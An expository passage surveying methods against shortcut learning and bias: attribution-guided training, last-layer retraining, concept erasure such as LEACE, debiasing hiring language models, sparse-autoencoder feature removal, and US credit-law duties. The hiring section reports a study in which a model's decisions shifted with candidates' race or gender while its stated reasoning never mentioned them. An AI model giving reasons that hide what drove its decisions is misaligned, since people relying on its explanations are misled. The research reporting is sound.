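Ghitu and colleagues combine the two ideas in a single penalty. It applies to the steepest slope anywhere within a distance ε of the training point, moving only the marked features:

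λ × max over changes ξ of size up to ε: ‖ m × slope at (x + m × ξ) ‖

Here m is the mask, which is 1 for irrelevant features. In the brightness example, an ε of 0.5 reaches the point where the slope is 6, so the penalty now applies. If the slope stays below δ throughout the range, a change of up to ε moves the output by at most δ × ε.

Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for a neural network, so the paper tests three approximations. One samples random changes and takes the worst, and another searches for a bad change step by step. Both can miss the true maximum. The third calculates a guaranteed upper bound, but it overstates the slope. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, on the group of images or texts it handled worst.

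| Dataset | No guidance | Slope penalty | Slope penalty and perturbation | Random | Search | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with decoy squares | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with decoy squares | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with decoy words | 0.1 | 64.7 | not tested | 74.0 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Skin lesions with real patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |
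| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 |

The upper bound did best on three of the four datasets it was tested on, but it was not tested on the largest networks in the study. The random version is less dependable. On the plant images, its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points between runs, and its average accuracy (67.2%) was lower than the unguided model's (70.8%).

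### Explanations that improve more than decisions

When training moves a model's attributions onto the approved region, the model may have changed what it relies on, or only the attributions may have changed. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained models to name the item, with its outline as the approved evidence. They added one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the top left corner, a background whose subject was paired with the class, or a color cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% by chance. The models were ResNet18, a standard image network trained from scratch, and ViT-B/16, a pretrained transformer.

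They compared four additions to the training loss:

| Objective | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the item when everything else is blanked out |
| Uncertainty | Give all classes equal probability when the item is covered |
| Invariance | Keep attribution from falling outside the item |
| Alignment | Make the attribution map match the outline |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the outline to create extra training images, which is called *rationale-based data augmentation*. Invariance and Alignment act on the attributions, as Ross and colleagues' penalty does.

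The researchers then measured four things:

- *Robustness* is accuracy on test images where the shortcut is random.
- *Reliance* is accuracy on images showing only the item, minus accuracy on images showing only the shortcut.
- Plausibility is the share of attribution that falls inside the outline.
- Fidelity is whether the prediction changes sooner when they disturb high-attribution pixels first than when they disturb low-attribution ones first.

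Data augmentation raised accuracy on the random-shortcut images by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the models relied more on the item. The objectives acting on attributions raised the share of attribution inside the outline by up to 14 points but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. Sufficiency was the most effective at changing behavior, mainly against colored squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, while Uncertainty rarely helped. None of the objectives made much difference when the shortcut was weak or absent. The transformer showed the same pattern, with less room for improvement.

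Plausibility also improved most for gradient-based attributions, the kind that training had penalized, and less for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. An auditor who knows that a developer trained a model this way should therefore give little weight to a reassuring gradient heatmap and test the model's decisions directly.

Fidelity did not track robustness or plausibility. When backgrounds matched the class 95% of the time, the Sufficiency objective made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the item, yet fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. Dembinsky and colleagues saw a similar result with colored squares when they combined all four objectives. They suggest that the explanations had shifted toward the item more than the model's behavior had. The original model's explanations could score well on fidelity because they highlighted the square the model was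 using.

Color casts were the hardest shortcut to correct. Blanking out the background removes a square in the corner or a misleading scene, but a color cast also tints the item itself, so the shortcut remains in the part of the image the model is supposed to use. The hospital information in the pneumonia study was similarly spread across the X-ray, so outlining the lungs would have left much of it inside the outline.

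The reported gains are probably optimistic because the researchers chose each objective's weight by the model's accuracy on test images where the shortcut was randomized. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut has no such images. On test images that kept the shortcut, guidance often lowered accuracy, so an ordinary test could lead the developer to reject a model that had improved.

### Physical targets and small datasets

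A target derived from physics may work better than one outlined by a person. Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), in *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack in sheet metal from measurements of how the surface moved. These measurements contain artifacts along the crack, and an unguided network's attribution concentrated there. Engineers can calculate the stress around a crack tip, so they used the high-stress region as the target.

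They trained ten networks for each of several targets and tested them on specimens of a different size under a different load. *Reliability*, the share of images in which a network marked exactly one connected patch, averaged 0.94 with a target that divided high stress from low and 0.86 without guidance. With a target that faded gradually with the stress, reliability was only 0.67, lower than with two deliberately misleading targets that drew attribution to the corners (0.78 and 0.85).

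Both stress targets had the same physics, so a correct theory doesn't guarantee a benefit. Both did improve accuracy and fidelity on familiar specimens, whereas the misleading targets made fidelity worse. These are best-case figures because each network was picked at its best point in validation, and reliability doesn't measure whether the patch is in the right place.

Marked evidence can also make up for a shortage of data. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, alternate between two steps. The first trains the network on the labels. The second passes each image through the network's early layers twice, once whole and once with only the marked region visible, and trains an added layer to make the whole image's internal features resemble those of the marked region. With 60 photographs of two nearly identical bird species and marks on their beaks, accuracy rose from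 68.4% to 86.0%. The slope penalty reached 74.9%, and on simple drawings it rarely beat training on labels alone. When Tao and Shokri planted colored squares in the bird photographs, accuracy on clean images was 87.8% with their method and 69.8% without marks.

Like Sufficiency, this method uses the marks to change what the network processes rather than to correct a heatmap. That may be why it works better than the slope penalty, but the evidence comes from very small networks and two-class tasks.

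### Retraining only the last layer

A less laborious approach needs no marks on individual images. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) observed that a network can learn the right features but give them too little weight. They trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the same network reached 93.7%, almost as good as one trained on balanced backgrounds (94.7%).

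The method therefore keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer, which combines the internal features into a decision. The refitting uses a small dataset with equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut, and takes minutes on one graphics processor. It works only if the earlier layers have learned the right features, which they may not do when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and is much simpler than the real evidence. The bird networks also benefited from pretraining on a large image collection.

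In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated the bird experiment, and accuracy on the worst group rose by a similar amount, from 72.9% to 92.6%. They then tried the method on photographs of skin lesions. In the original data, colored patches appear beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones, so they pasted patches onto some malignant images to complete the balanced set.

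| Group | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues inspected activation maps and concluded that the retrained model still partly relied on the patches. Some of its internal features responded to the lesion in images without a patch but to the patch in images that had one, and reweighting can't separate those two responses within a single feature.

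Much of the improvement on malignant lesions may come from the model simply predicting cancer more often, since half of the retraining images were malignant, compared with only 12% of the original training images. That would also explain the extra false alarms on benign lesions. The new last layer may also have learned to treat a pasted patch as a sign of cancer, because pasted patches made no difference to accuracy on malignant lesions before retraining but raised it by 13 points afterwards.

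### What marks cost and what they miss

Tao and Shokri price crowd work at 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for marking a region, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with a label alone. They argue that the marks are worth it, but their results suggest that this depends on the size of the dataset. On drawings of foxes and cats, 100 images with both cost $4.80 and gave 79.9% accuracy, while 500 with labels alone cost $6 and gave 75.4%. With more data, labels alone cost less and gave slightly higher accuracy, at $18 and 88.1% for 1,500 images, compared with $24 and 87.4% for 500 images with both. However, more labels don't help against a shortcut that is also present in the new data, and a radiologist's time costs far more than a crowd worker's.

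Marking only some of the images can be enough. In a toy problem, Ross and colleagues switched a network from one rule to another by annotating about 5% of the images, or only 0.2% when every training batch included some annotated ones. Ghitu and colleagues report that marking 20% of the examples can be enough, and that the quality of the marks matters more than their number. Oversized marks of irrelevant regions did the most damage because they also covered real evidence, while undersized marks did little harm.

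The harder requirement is knowing the shortcut beforehand. Someone has to recognize the token as irrelevant before marking it, and has to know what to balance before building a balanced set for retraining the last layer. Ghitu and colleagues also warn that suppressing one shortcut can make a model rely more on another. Tao and Shokri instead mark the relevant evidence, which guards against unforeseen shortcuts as long as those shortcuts lie outside the marked region.

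Ross and colleagues offer a partial alternative for developers who have no data marking which features are irrelevant. They train a model, mark whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, train another and repeat, then let an expert choose among the results. On the digits with gray squares, the second model already ignored the squares. The expert still has to recognize when a model relies on a bad reason, and some of the later models went back to using the squares.

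For tabular data, the method often adds little beyond deleting a column and refitting the model. If a lender marks the same column as irrelevant for every applicant and the penalty is strong enough, the result is the same, and the model can still rely on other proxies. Marking features is more useful when the irrelevant part differs from case to case, such as a token that appears in a different corner of each X-ray.

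## Removing a concept from a model's internal activations

Marking the irrelevant parts of an input works only when the unwanted evidence is confined to specific parts. A language model can infer an applicant's race from a name, a college or a club, and that information can then spread through its later computations. *Concept erasure* instead edits the model's activations so that a classifier, usually a linear one, can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them. The model's weights can stay the same, and the developer applies the edit whenever the model runs.

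### Finding and removing a direction

For each input, a layer of the model computes a list of numbers, called an *activation*, that can have thousands of entries. To find how activations encode an attribute, a developer runs the model on inputs from two groups that differ in that attribute, averages the activations of each group and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length 1 gives a *direction*, u. The position of an activation x along this direction is x·u, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in x and u.

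The developer can *project out* the direction, which sets every activation's position along it to zero:

edited x = x − (x·u) u

Another option, known as *affine concept editing*, moves every activation to b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions:

edited x = x − (x·u − b) u

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, which average (6.5, 4.5) for group A and (3.5, 0.5) for group B. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The groups' average positions along u are 7.5 and 2.5, so b is 5.

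| | Original | Projected out | Moved to midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of group A | (6.5, 4.5) | (2, −1.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| Average of group B | (3.5, 0.5) | (2, −1.5) | (5, 2.5) |
| One applicant from A | (8, 4) | (3.2, −2.4) | (6.2, 1.6) |
| One applicant from B | (4, 2) | (1.6, −1.2) | (4.6, 2.8) |

After either edit, the two groups have the same average, and the two applicants still differ in whatever the remaining direction encodes. Projecting out the direction moves the group A applicant's activation by 8 units, while the midpoint edit moves it by only 3. Later layers were trained on ordinary activations, so they may malfunction if an edit moves an activation far outside the usual range.

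### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if two groups have the same average activations, no linear classifier can predict group membership better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss, including the standard training losses. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so equal average activations give the groups equal average scores, whatever the weights. The paper also proves that if the averages differ at all, some linear classifier can do better.

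Both edits in the table meet this condition. The paper's own method, *least-squares concept erasure* or LEACE, meets it with the smallest average change to the activations. For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies to

edited x = x − [ dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d ] d

Here d is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations' numbers vary together. Like projection, LEACE moves each activation along d, but the distance also depends on Σ.

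The same formula works on ordinary input columns. In the lending model with ten postcode flags, members of G have more flags on average and the same incomes. An applicant with eight of the ten flags set has a mean flag value of 0.8, compared with 0.5 across all applicants, so LEACE subtracts 0.3 from each of that applicant's flags. Any linear model fitted to the edited records gives both groups the same average score, whereas deleting the column for G left 85% of the gap.

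However, a nonlinear model could still recover the original number of flags from the edited values, and with it most of the flags' information about G. The applicant with eight flags now has values of 0.7 and −0.3, while an applicant with two flags has 1.3 and 0.3.

Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased concepts from the activations of real networks. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' activations for photographs of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. On new photographs, linear classifiers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55. This is slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance because LEACE's guarantee against linear recovery covers only the data used to fit the edit. Small neural networks recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90.

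Stronger erasure is possible, but it also removes more of the other information in the activations. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), the fewer dimensions the method kept, the harder the attribute was to recover. The LEACE paper conjectures that, in general, preventing nonlinear classifiers from recovering a concept will damage the activations unless the method uses detailed knowledge of how the data was generated.

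Even a linear classifier can stay biased after LEACE. Researchers tested this on BERT, an older language model, with a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They measured how much the share of correct predictions within a profession differed between men and women. Erasing gender reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE's guarantee applies to men and women overall, so differences between them can remain within a profession.

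### When the attribute predicts the right answer

He and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable when the attribute and the correct answer are associated. Their main example is the chest drain shortcut. In 19,237 X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 88% of the images with a drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

Suppose that a linear score rises by s when a lung has collapsed, with or without a drain. Images with a drain then score 0.88s − 0.11s = 0.77s higher on average, because 88% of them show a collapsed lung and only 11% of the other images do. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. To stay informative, the score must therefore be 0.77s lower for a patient with a drain than for a patient with the same diagnosis and no drain. The edit replaces a bias toward finding disease in treated patients with a bias against finding it.

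He et al. instead erase the drain separately within each diagnosis. They measure the difference in activations between patients with and without a drain, first among those with a collapsed lung and then among those without one, and remove both directions. The table gives AUCs for RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on chest X-rays. The second and third rows compare collapsed lungs with images that show neither condition.

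| Task | Original | LEACE | Erased within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect any collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detect one with a drain, linear classifier | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Detect one without a drain, linear classifier | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Detect any collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Detect a drain when the diagnosis is known | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

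LEACE harmed detection of treated patients most, as expected from the proof. It also made untreated patients harder to find, which matters more in an emergency department. Erasing within each diagnosis avoided most of this harm and hid the drain about as well, but a nonlinear classifier could still detect the drain after either method.

The within-diagnosis version needs examples of every combination of drain and diagnosis. Only about 100 images with a drain but no collapsed lung were available for fitting, so one of the two directions was imprecise. On the faces, where most pairs of attributes were only weakly associated, the two methods performed almost equally well. A developer should probably erase an attribute within each outcome when it strongly predicts the outcome and the outcome labels are trustworthy. If the labels are biased, as in the lending example, this method would preserve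 the bias.

### Anti-bias instructions in realistic hiring prompts

Users often try the simpler approach of telling a language model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They gave models real information technology résumés under names that signaled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The main results are averages over all four instructions.

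In simple prompts, the instructions appeared to work. The racial gap in interview rates was about 2 percentage points or less for four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and two sizes of Gemma-3. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black candidates. When the description came from Meta's careers page, gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest overall gap was 12 points, though some individual instructions gave gaps of up to 15.

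Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. When the researchers asked the commercial models to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

All the gaps favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men, as in most audits of recent instruction-tuned models. The praise of diversity in Meta's description doesn't seem to explain this direction, because the gaps were of a similar size after that language was removed.

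Removing names didn't solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni technology network to anonymized résumés. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard University and Morehouse College, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. The open models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and location, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

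Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' stated reasons, even where the gaps between groups were statistically significant. The researchers also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning turned on, in a setting where its interview rates were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and women. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither was ever cited in its reasoning. Random variation may explain some of those changes, but not the 10 to 11 point gap.

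### Editing the hiring models

Karvonen and Marks then edited the four open models, using affine concept editing at every layer:

1. Run the model on artificial decision scenarios that differ in the person's race or gender, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by its standard deviation so that numbers with a large range don't dominate. Scale the result to a length of 1.
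3. Find the midpoint between the groups along this direction.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to the midpoints for race and gender, at every word or piece of a word.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most settings and below 2.5 points in all. The directions came from artificial scenarios, but they also worked on real résumés, with different companies and with the instruction to be highly selective. They also removed most of the gap between colleges, even though the researchers hadn't used colleges to find the race direction. This is the best evidence that the models had treated the colleges as a sign of race.

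The side effects varied between models. In settings that had been unbiased, average interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

Projecting out the directions instead of using midpoints worked for Mistral and Gemma-2, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The Gemma-3 models have unusually large activations, which may make them more sensitive to edits.

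The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee because dividing by the standard deviations tilts the direction. In the two-number example, if the second number varies twice as much as the first, the direction becomes (0.83, 0.55). After the edit, the group averages still differ by about (−0.9, 1.4), which a linear classifier could detect. The evidence for the method is therefore that it changes decisions, which doesn't prove that the information is gone. The main results are also average gaps, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

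The tests covered only two races and two genders, and the prompts lacked full job descriptions. Still, the edit kept the gap below 2.5 points in every setting, which is much better than the instructions achieved. An employer that can run an open model has good reason to try the edit, provided it repeats the paired tests on its own prompts.

### Edits that fail in a new format

Nguyen and Tan (2025) reported less encouraging results in an earlier study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, on invented applicants for college places and jobs. To measure bias, they created four versions of each applicant, with the same qualifications but different races, and took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. They then averaged over applicants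 and multiplied by 100, which gives a score from 0, if race never changes a decision, to at most 50.

Anti-bias instructions either increased bias or led the models to give nearly every applicant the same decision. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its hiring bias score from 8.55 to 20.34, and emphasizing the instruction made it reject everyone. LLaMA accepted almost all applicants under most of the instructions.

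To find where race was encoded, Nguyen and Tan used *distributed alignment search*. This method searches for a part of the activations that, when copied from one applicant's run into another's, has the same effect on the decision as swapping the applicants' names. In Gemma, copying this part reproduced the effect of a name swap in up to 85% of cases. The researchers then replaced this part with its average over all races.

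This averaging cut Gemma's bias score from 13.54 to 5.75 in admissions and from 8.55 to 5.31 in hiring. Projecting the part out entirely lowered the admissions score further, to 2.60, but in hiring the model rejected everyone. For LLaMA, the averaging reduced bias in admissions by 32% but failed in hiring.

Nguyen and Tan also tested whether the part they had found in admissions worked elsewhere:

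- In hiring decisions, it reduced Gemma's score from 7.28 to 2.67.
- When the prompt listed the applicant's details as bullet points instead of sentences, the edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%.
- When the prompt stated the applicant's race, the score fell from 22.32 to 4.83. But averaging the entire layer, with no attempt to isolate race, gave almost the same result (5.05).

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Nguyen and Tan used much smaller models than most of those that Karvonen and Marks edited, and they changed only one layer, at the last position in the prompt. In Gemma, they edited a subspace with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, which probably contained much more than race. Projecting out 500 random dimensions also made the model reject everyone. Karvonen and Marks changed one direction per attribute at every layer, so each edit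 was much narrower. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time, so a developer can't assume that an edit will keep working when only the layout changes.

### Shortcut or shared biology

Concept erasure can also be used to audit a model. But as with glaucoma, if accuracy drops after age and sex are erased, the model may have used them as a shortcut, or the disease may resemble aging. Sharma designed a test to distinguish these explanations.

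The test pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Age and sex are almost useless for predicting the diagnosis among these pairs, so using them as a shortcut should not help the model, and erasing them should not lower its accuracy. But if the disease and aging look alike, erasing age should still lower accuracy.

Removing any two directions can lower accuracy, so the test includes a control. Sharma randomly reassigned ages and sexes among the patients, built two directions from the shuffled data and erased those instead. The *excess loss* is the loss from erasing the real directions minus the average loss from erasing the shuffled ones. Without this control, disease and age would have seemed to overlap strongly in one chest X-ray model. In an early layer, erasing the real directions lowered AUC on matched patients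 by 0.023, but erasing the shuffled ones lowered it by 0.024.

Sharma applied the test to six models, three for retinal photographs and three for chest X-rays, with two datasets or diseases each. Each result is an average over 20 ways of pairing the patients. The table gives the largest loss of AUC among the three models in each row.

| Disease and data | Loss, all patients | Excess loss, matched on age | Excess loss, matched on age and sex |
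|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.0009 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 0.090 | none | not tested |
| Enlarged heart | 0.026 | 0.008 | 0.0002 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.022 | below 0.001 | 0.0004 |

Erasing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and task, and matching on both removed essentially all of that loss. Matching on age alone would have led to the wrong conclusion in four combinations, where the model had also used sex as a shortcut. An auditor might have mistaken that shortcut for shared biology.

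Sharma then checked the test on cases with known answers. Choosing younger healthy patients for ODIR-5K made age a better predictor of glaucoma, and one model's loss among all patients rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The excess loss after matching hardly changed (0.006 and 0.005), as it should if the test ignores shortcuts.

To test the opposite case, Sharma shifted the features of diseased patients along the age direction, so that the disease looked like aging. On the chest X-rays, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation produced an excess loss of 0.010, which the test could easily detect. On the retinal photographs, the same shift raised the loss among all patients from 0.022 to 0.081 but produced an excess of only 0.004. Sharma considers an excess below 0.005 unreliable because pure shortcuts sometimes produced false excesses of up to that size. The classifier apparently rebuilds most of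 the erased signal from correlated features.

The test could therefore miss an overlap large enough to explain the entire 0.022 loss on ODIR-5K. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all the losses. The chest X-ray results support this well, but the evidence is weaker for glaucoma. PAPILA had the largest losses but provided only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well.

Erasure would not have made these models safe to use either. Afterwards, linear classifiers could identify patients aged 60 or over no better than chance, the usual sign of success. But on ODIR-5K, a small neural network using features from the retinal model RETFound still identified these patients with an AUC of 0.721 after LEACE, compared with 0.722 before. An auditor should therefore check an erasure with a classifier at least as flexible as the model that will use the features.

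Further training can also strengthen a shortcut. When Sharma partly retrained RETFound on PAPILA, its AUC stayed about the same, at 0.83 to 0.84, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On ODIR-5K, which is larger and has a weaker link between age and glaucoma, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. A hospital that adapts a model to its own patients should therefore repeat the audit afterwards.

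### Switching off individual features

All these methods require the developer to name the attribute first. *Sparse autoencoders* may help with shortcuts that nobody has thought of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

Each v is a direction, each f measures how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalizes active features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as female pronouns, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones.

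Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features in a method called SHIFT:

1. Train a classifier on the model's activations, using the biased data.
2. Estimate how much the classifier's output would change if each feature were zero.
3. Have a person look at the text that activates the most influential features and judge whether each one is relevant to the task.
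4. Set the irrelevant features to zero and, if desired, retrain the classifier on what remains.

They tested it on a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses. In the training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession, how often it matched their gender, and its lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

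| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Switching off neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, without any examples of male nurses or female professors, whereas retraining only the last layer requires examples of every combination of gender and profession. But the language model, Pythia-70M, was tiny, and gender features are easy to recognize. A reviewer might well keep a less obvious proxy, such as a feature for women's colleges, because education seems relevant to a job. The autoencoders also failed to capture 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could remain in that part.

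*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test, now known as the *spurious correlation removal* benchmark. One version trains a probe to predict gender and switches off the features that contribute most to the probe's prediction, instead of asking a person to choose them. A good autoencoder stores gender in a few features separate from those for profession, so removing them makes the profession classifier more accurate on balanced data. The test is useful for measuring how cleanly an autoencoder separates two concepts, but it requires gender labels, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could find an unknown shortcut.

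*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the biography task with fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report that about 20% of the features in a standard autoencoder with 4,096 features never activate. Two autoencoders trained on the same data also often learn different features, so a list of features to switch off may not work for the next version. Brzozowski and Chung's training method nearly eliminates inactive features and makes the rest more consistent between training runs. On the spurious correlation benchmark, it improved results for one small model at every setting tested, but for another only when more features could be active at once.

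Finding a feature that corresponds to an attribute also doesn't show that the model relies on it. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested a model on the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the feature ranked first by a statistical measure of association had almost no effect on the answer, but switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403. Estimates based on the model's gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions based on correlation. SHIFT uses gradient-based estimates in its second step, so this criticism applies mainly to methods that choose features by correlation alone.

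Some features also mix a protected attribute with legitimate evidence. Sharma trained autoencoders on the retinal models and found that 7 of the 20 RETFound features most predictive of glaucoma were also among the 20 most predictive of age. Switching off those 7 would remove signs of the disease along with age.

When the developer already knows which attribute to remove, projecting out a direction may work better than switching off features. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (Bărbălau, Păduraru et al., 2025) compared the two methods on photographs of faces, in a model that had to recognize hair color without being influenced by gender. Switching off gender features reduced the gender imbalance in image search results from 0.114 to 0.061, but the AUC for the worst-off group fell from 0.755 to 0.528, close to chance. Combining the same features into one direction and projecting it out reduced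 the imbalance further, to 0.035, with a worst-group AUC of 0.629. A gentler version of the projection kept the worst-group AUC at 0.752 but left an imbalance of 0.079.

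## Legal rules and audits of deployed systems

When organizations use models to lend, hire or pay benefits, the law can restrict which features the models use, require reasons for their decisions or set standards for their outcomes. US credit law did all three until July 2026, when a federal rule removed the standard for outcomes.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids US lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the act, also requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. According to official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so ticking the closest reason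 on a standard form isn't enough. According to the copy of the commentary on CustomsMobile, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

This legal requirement of fidelity is limited. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender could truthfully cite an applicant's college without mentioning that it is a women's college. If a model spreads a proxy over dozens of weak features, the listed reasons might not include any of them.

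The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Under the commentary, a lender using credit scores may compare the applicant with the average applicant or with applicants who barely passed. The lender then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short.

In the lending model refitted without the column for group G, an applicant's score is their income minus 0.4 points, or minus 1.6 points if they have the postcode flag. Suppose incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the lender approves scores down to 2.4 points below the average income. An applicant with the flag who earns 1.2 points less than average scores 2.8 points below the average income, so the lender refuses them. Someone with the same income but no flag would score 1.6 points below it and get the loan.

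| Feature | Shortfall against all applicants | Shortfall against applicants who barely passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | none (0.08 above their average) |
| Postcode flag | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The main reason for the refusal is income when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but the only reason is the postcode when the comparison is with those who barely passed. The second comparison is more informative here, because the postcode decided the outcome. A lender that would rather not draw attention to postcodes could use the comparison with all applicants instead.

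In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB took the position that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents that day without questioning their content, according to the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies because it comes from Regulation B.

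### The federal rule on disparate impact

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognized disparate-impact claims. A lender defending a challenged practice had to show that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB ended its recognition of these claims in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 and effective July 21. Under the new text, ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

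The rule still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender that adds postcodes to its model to turn away Black applicants remains liable. But most proxies that arise in training are accidental, so they would probably be lawful under the new text.

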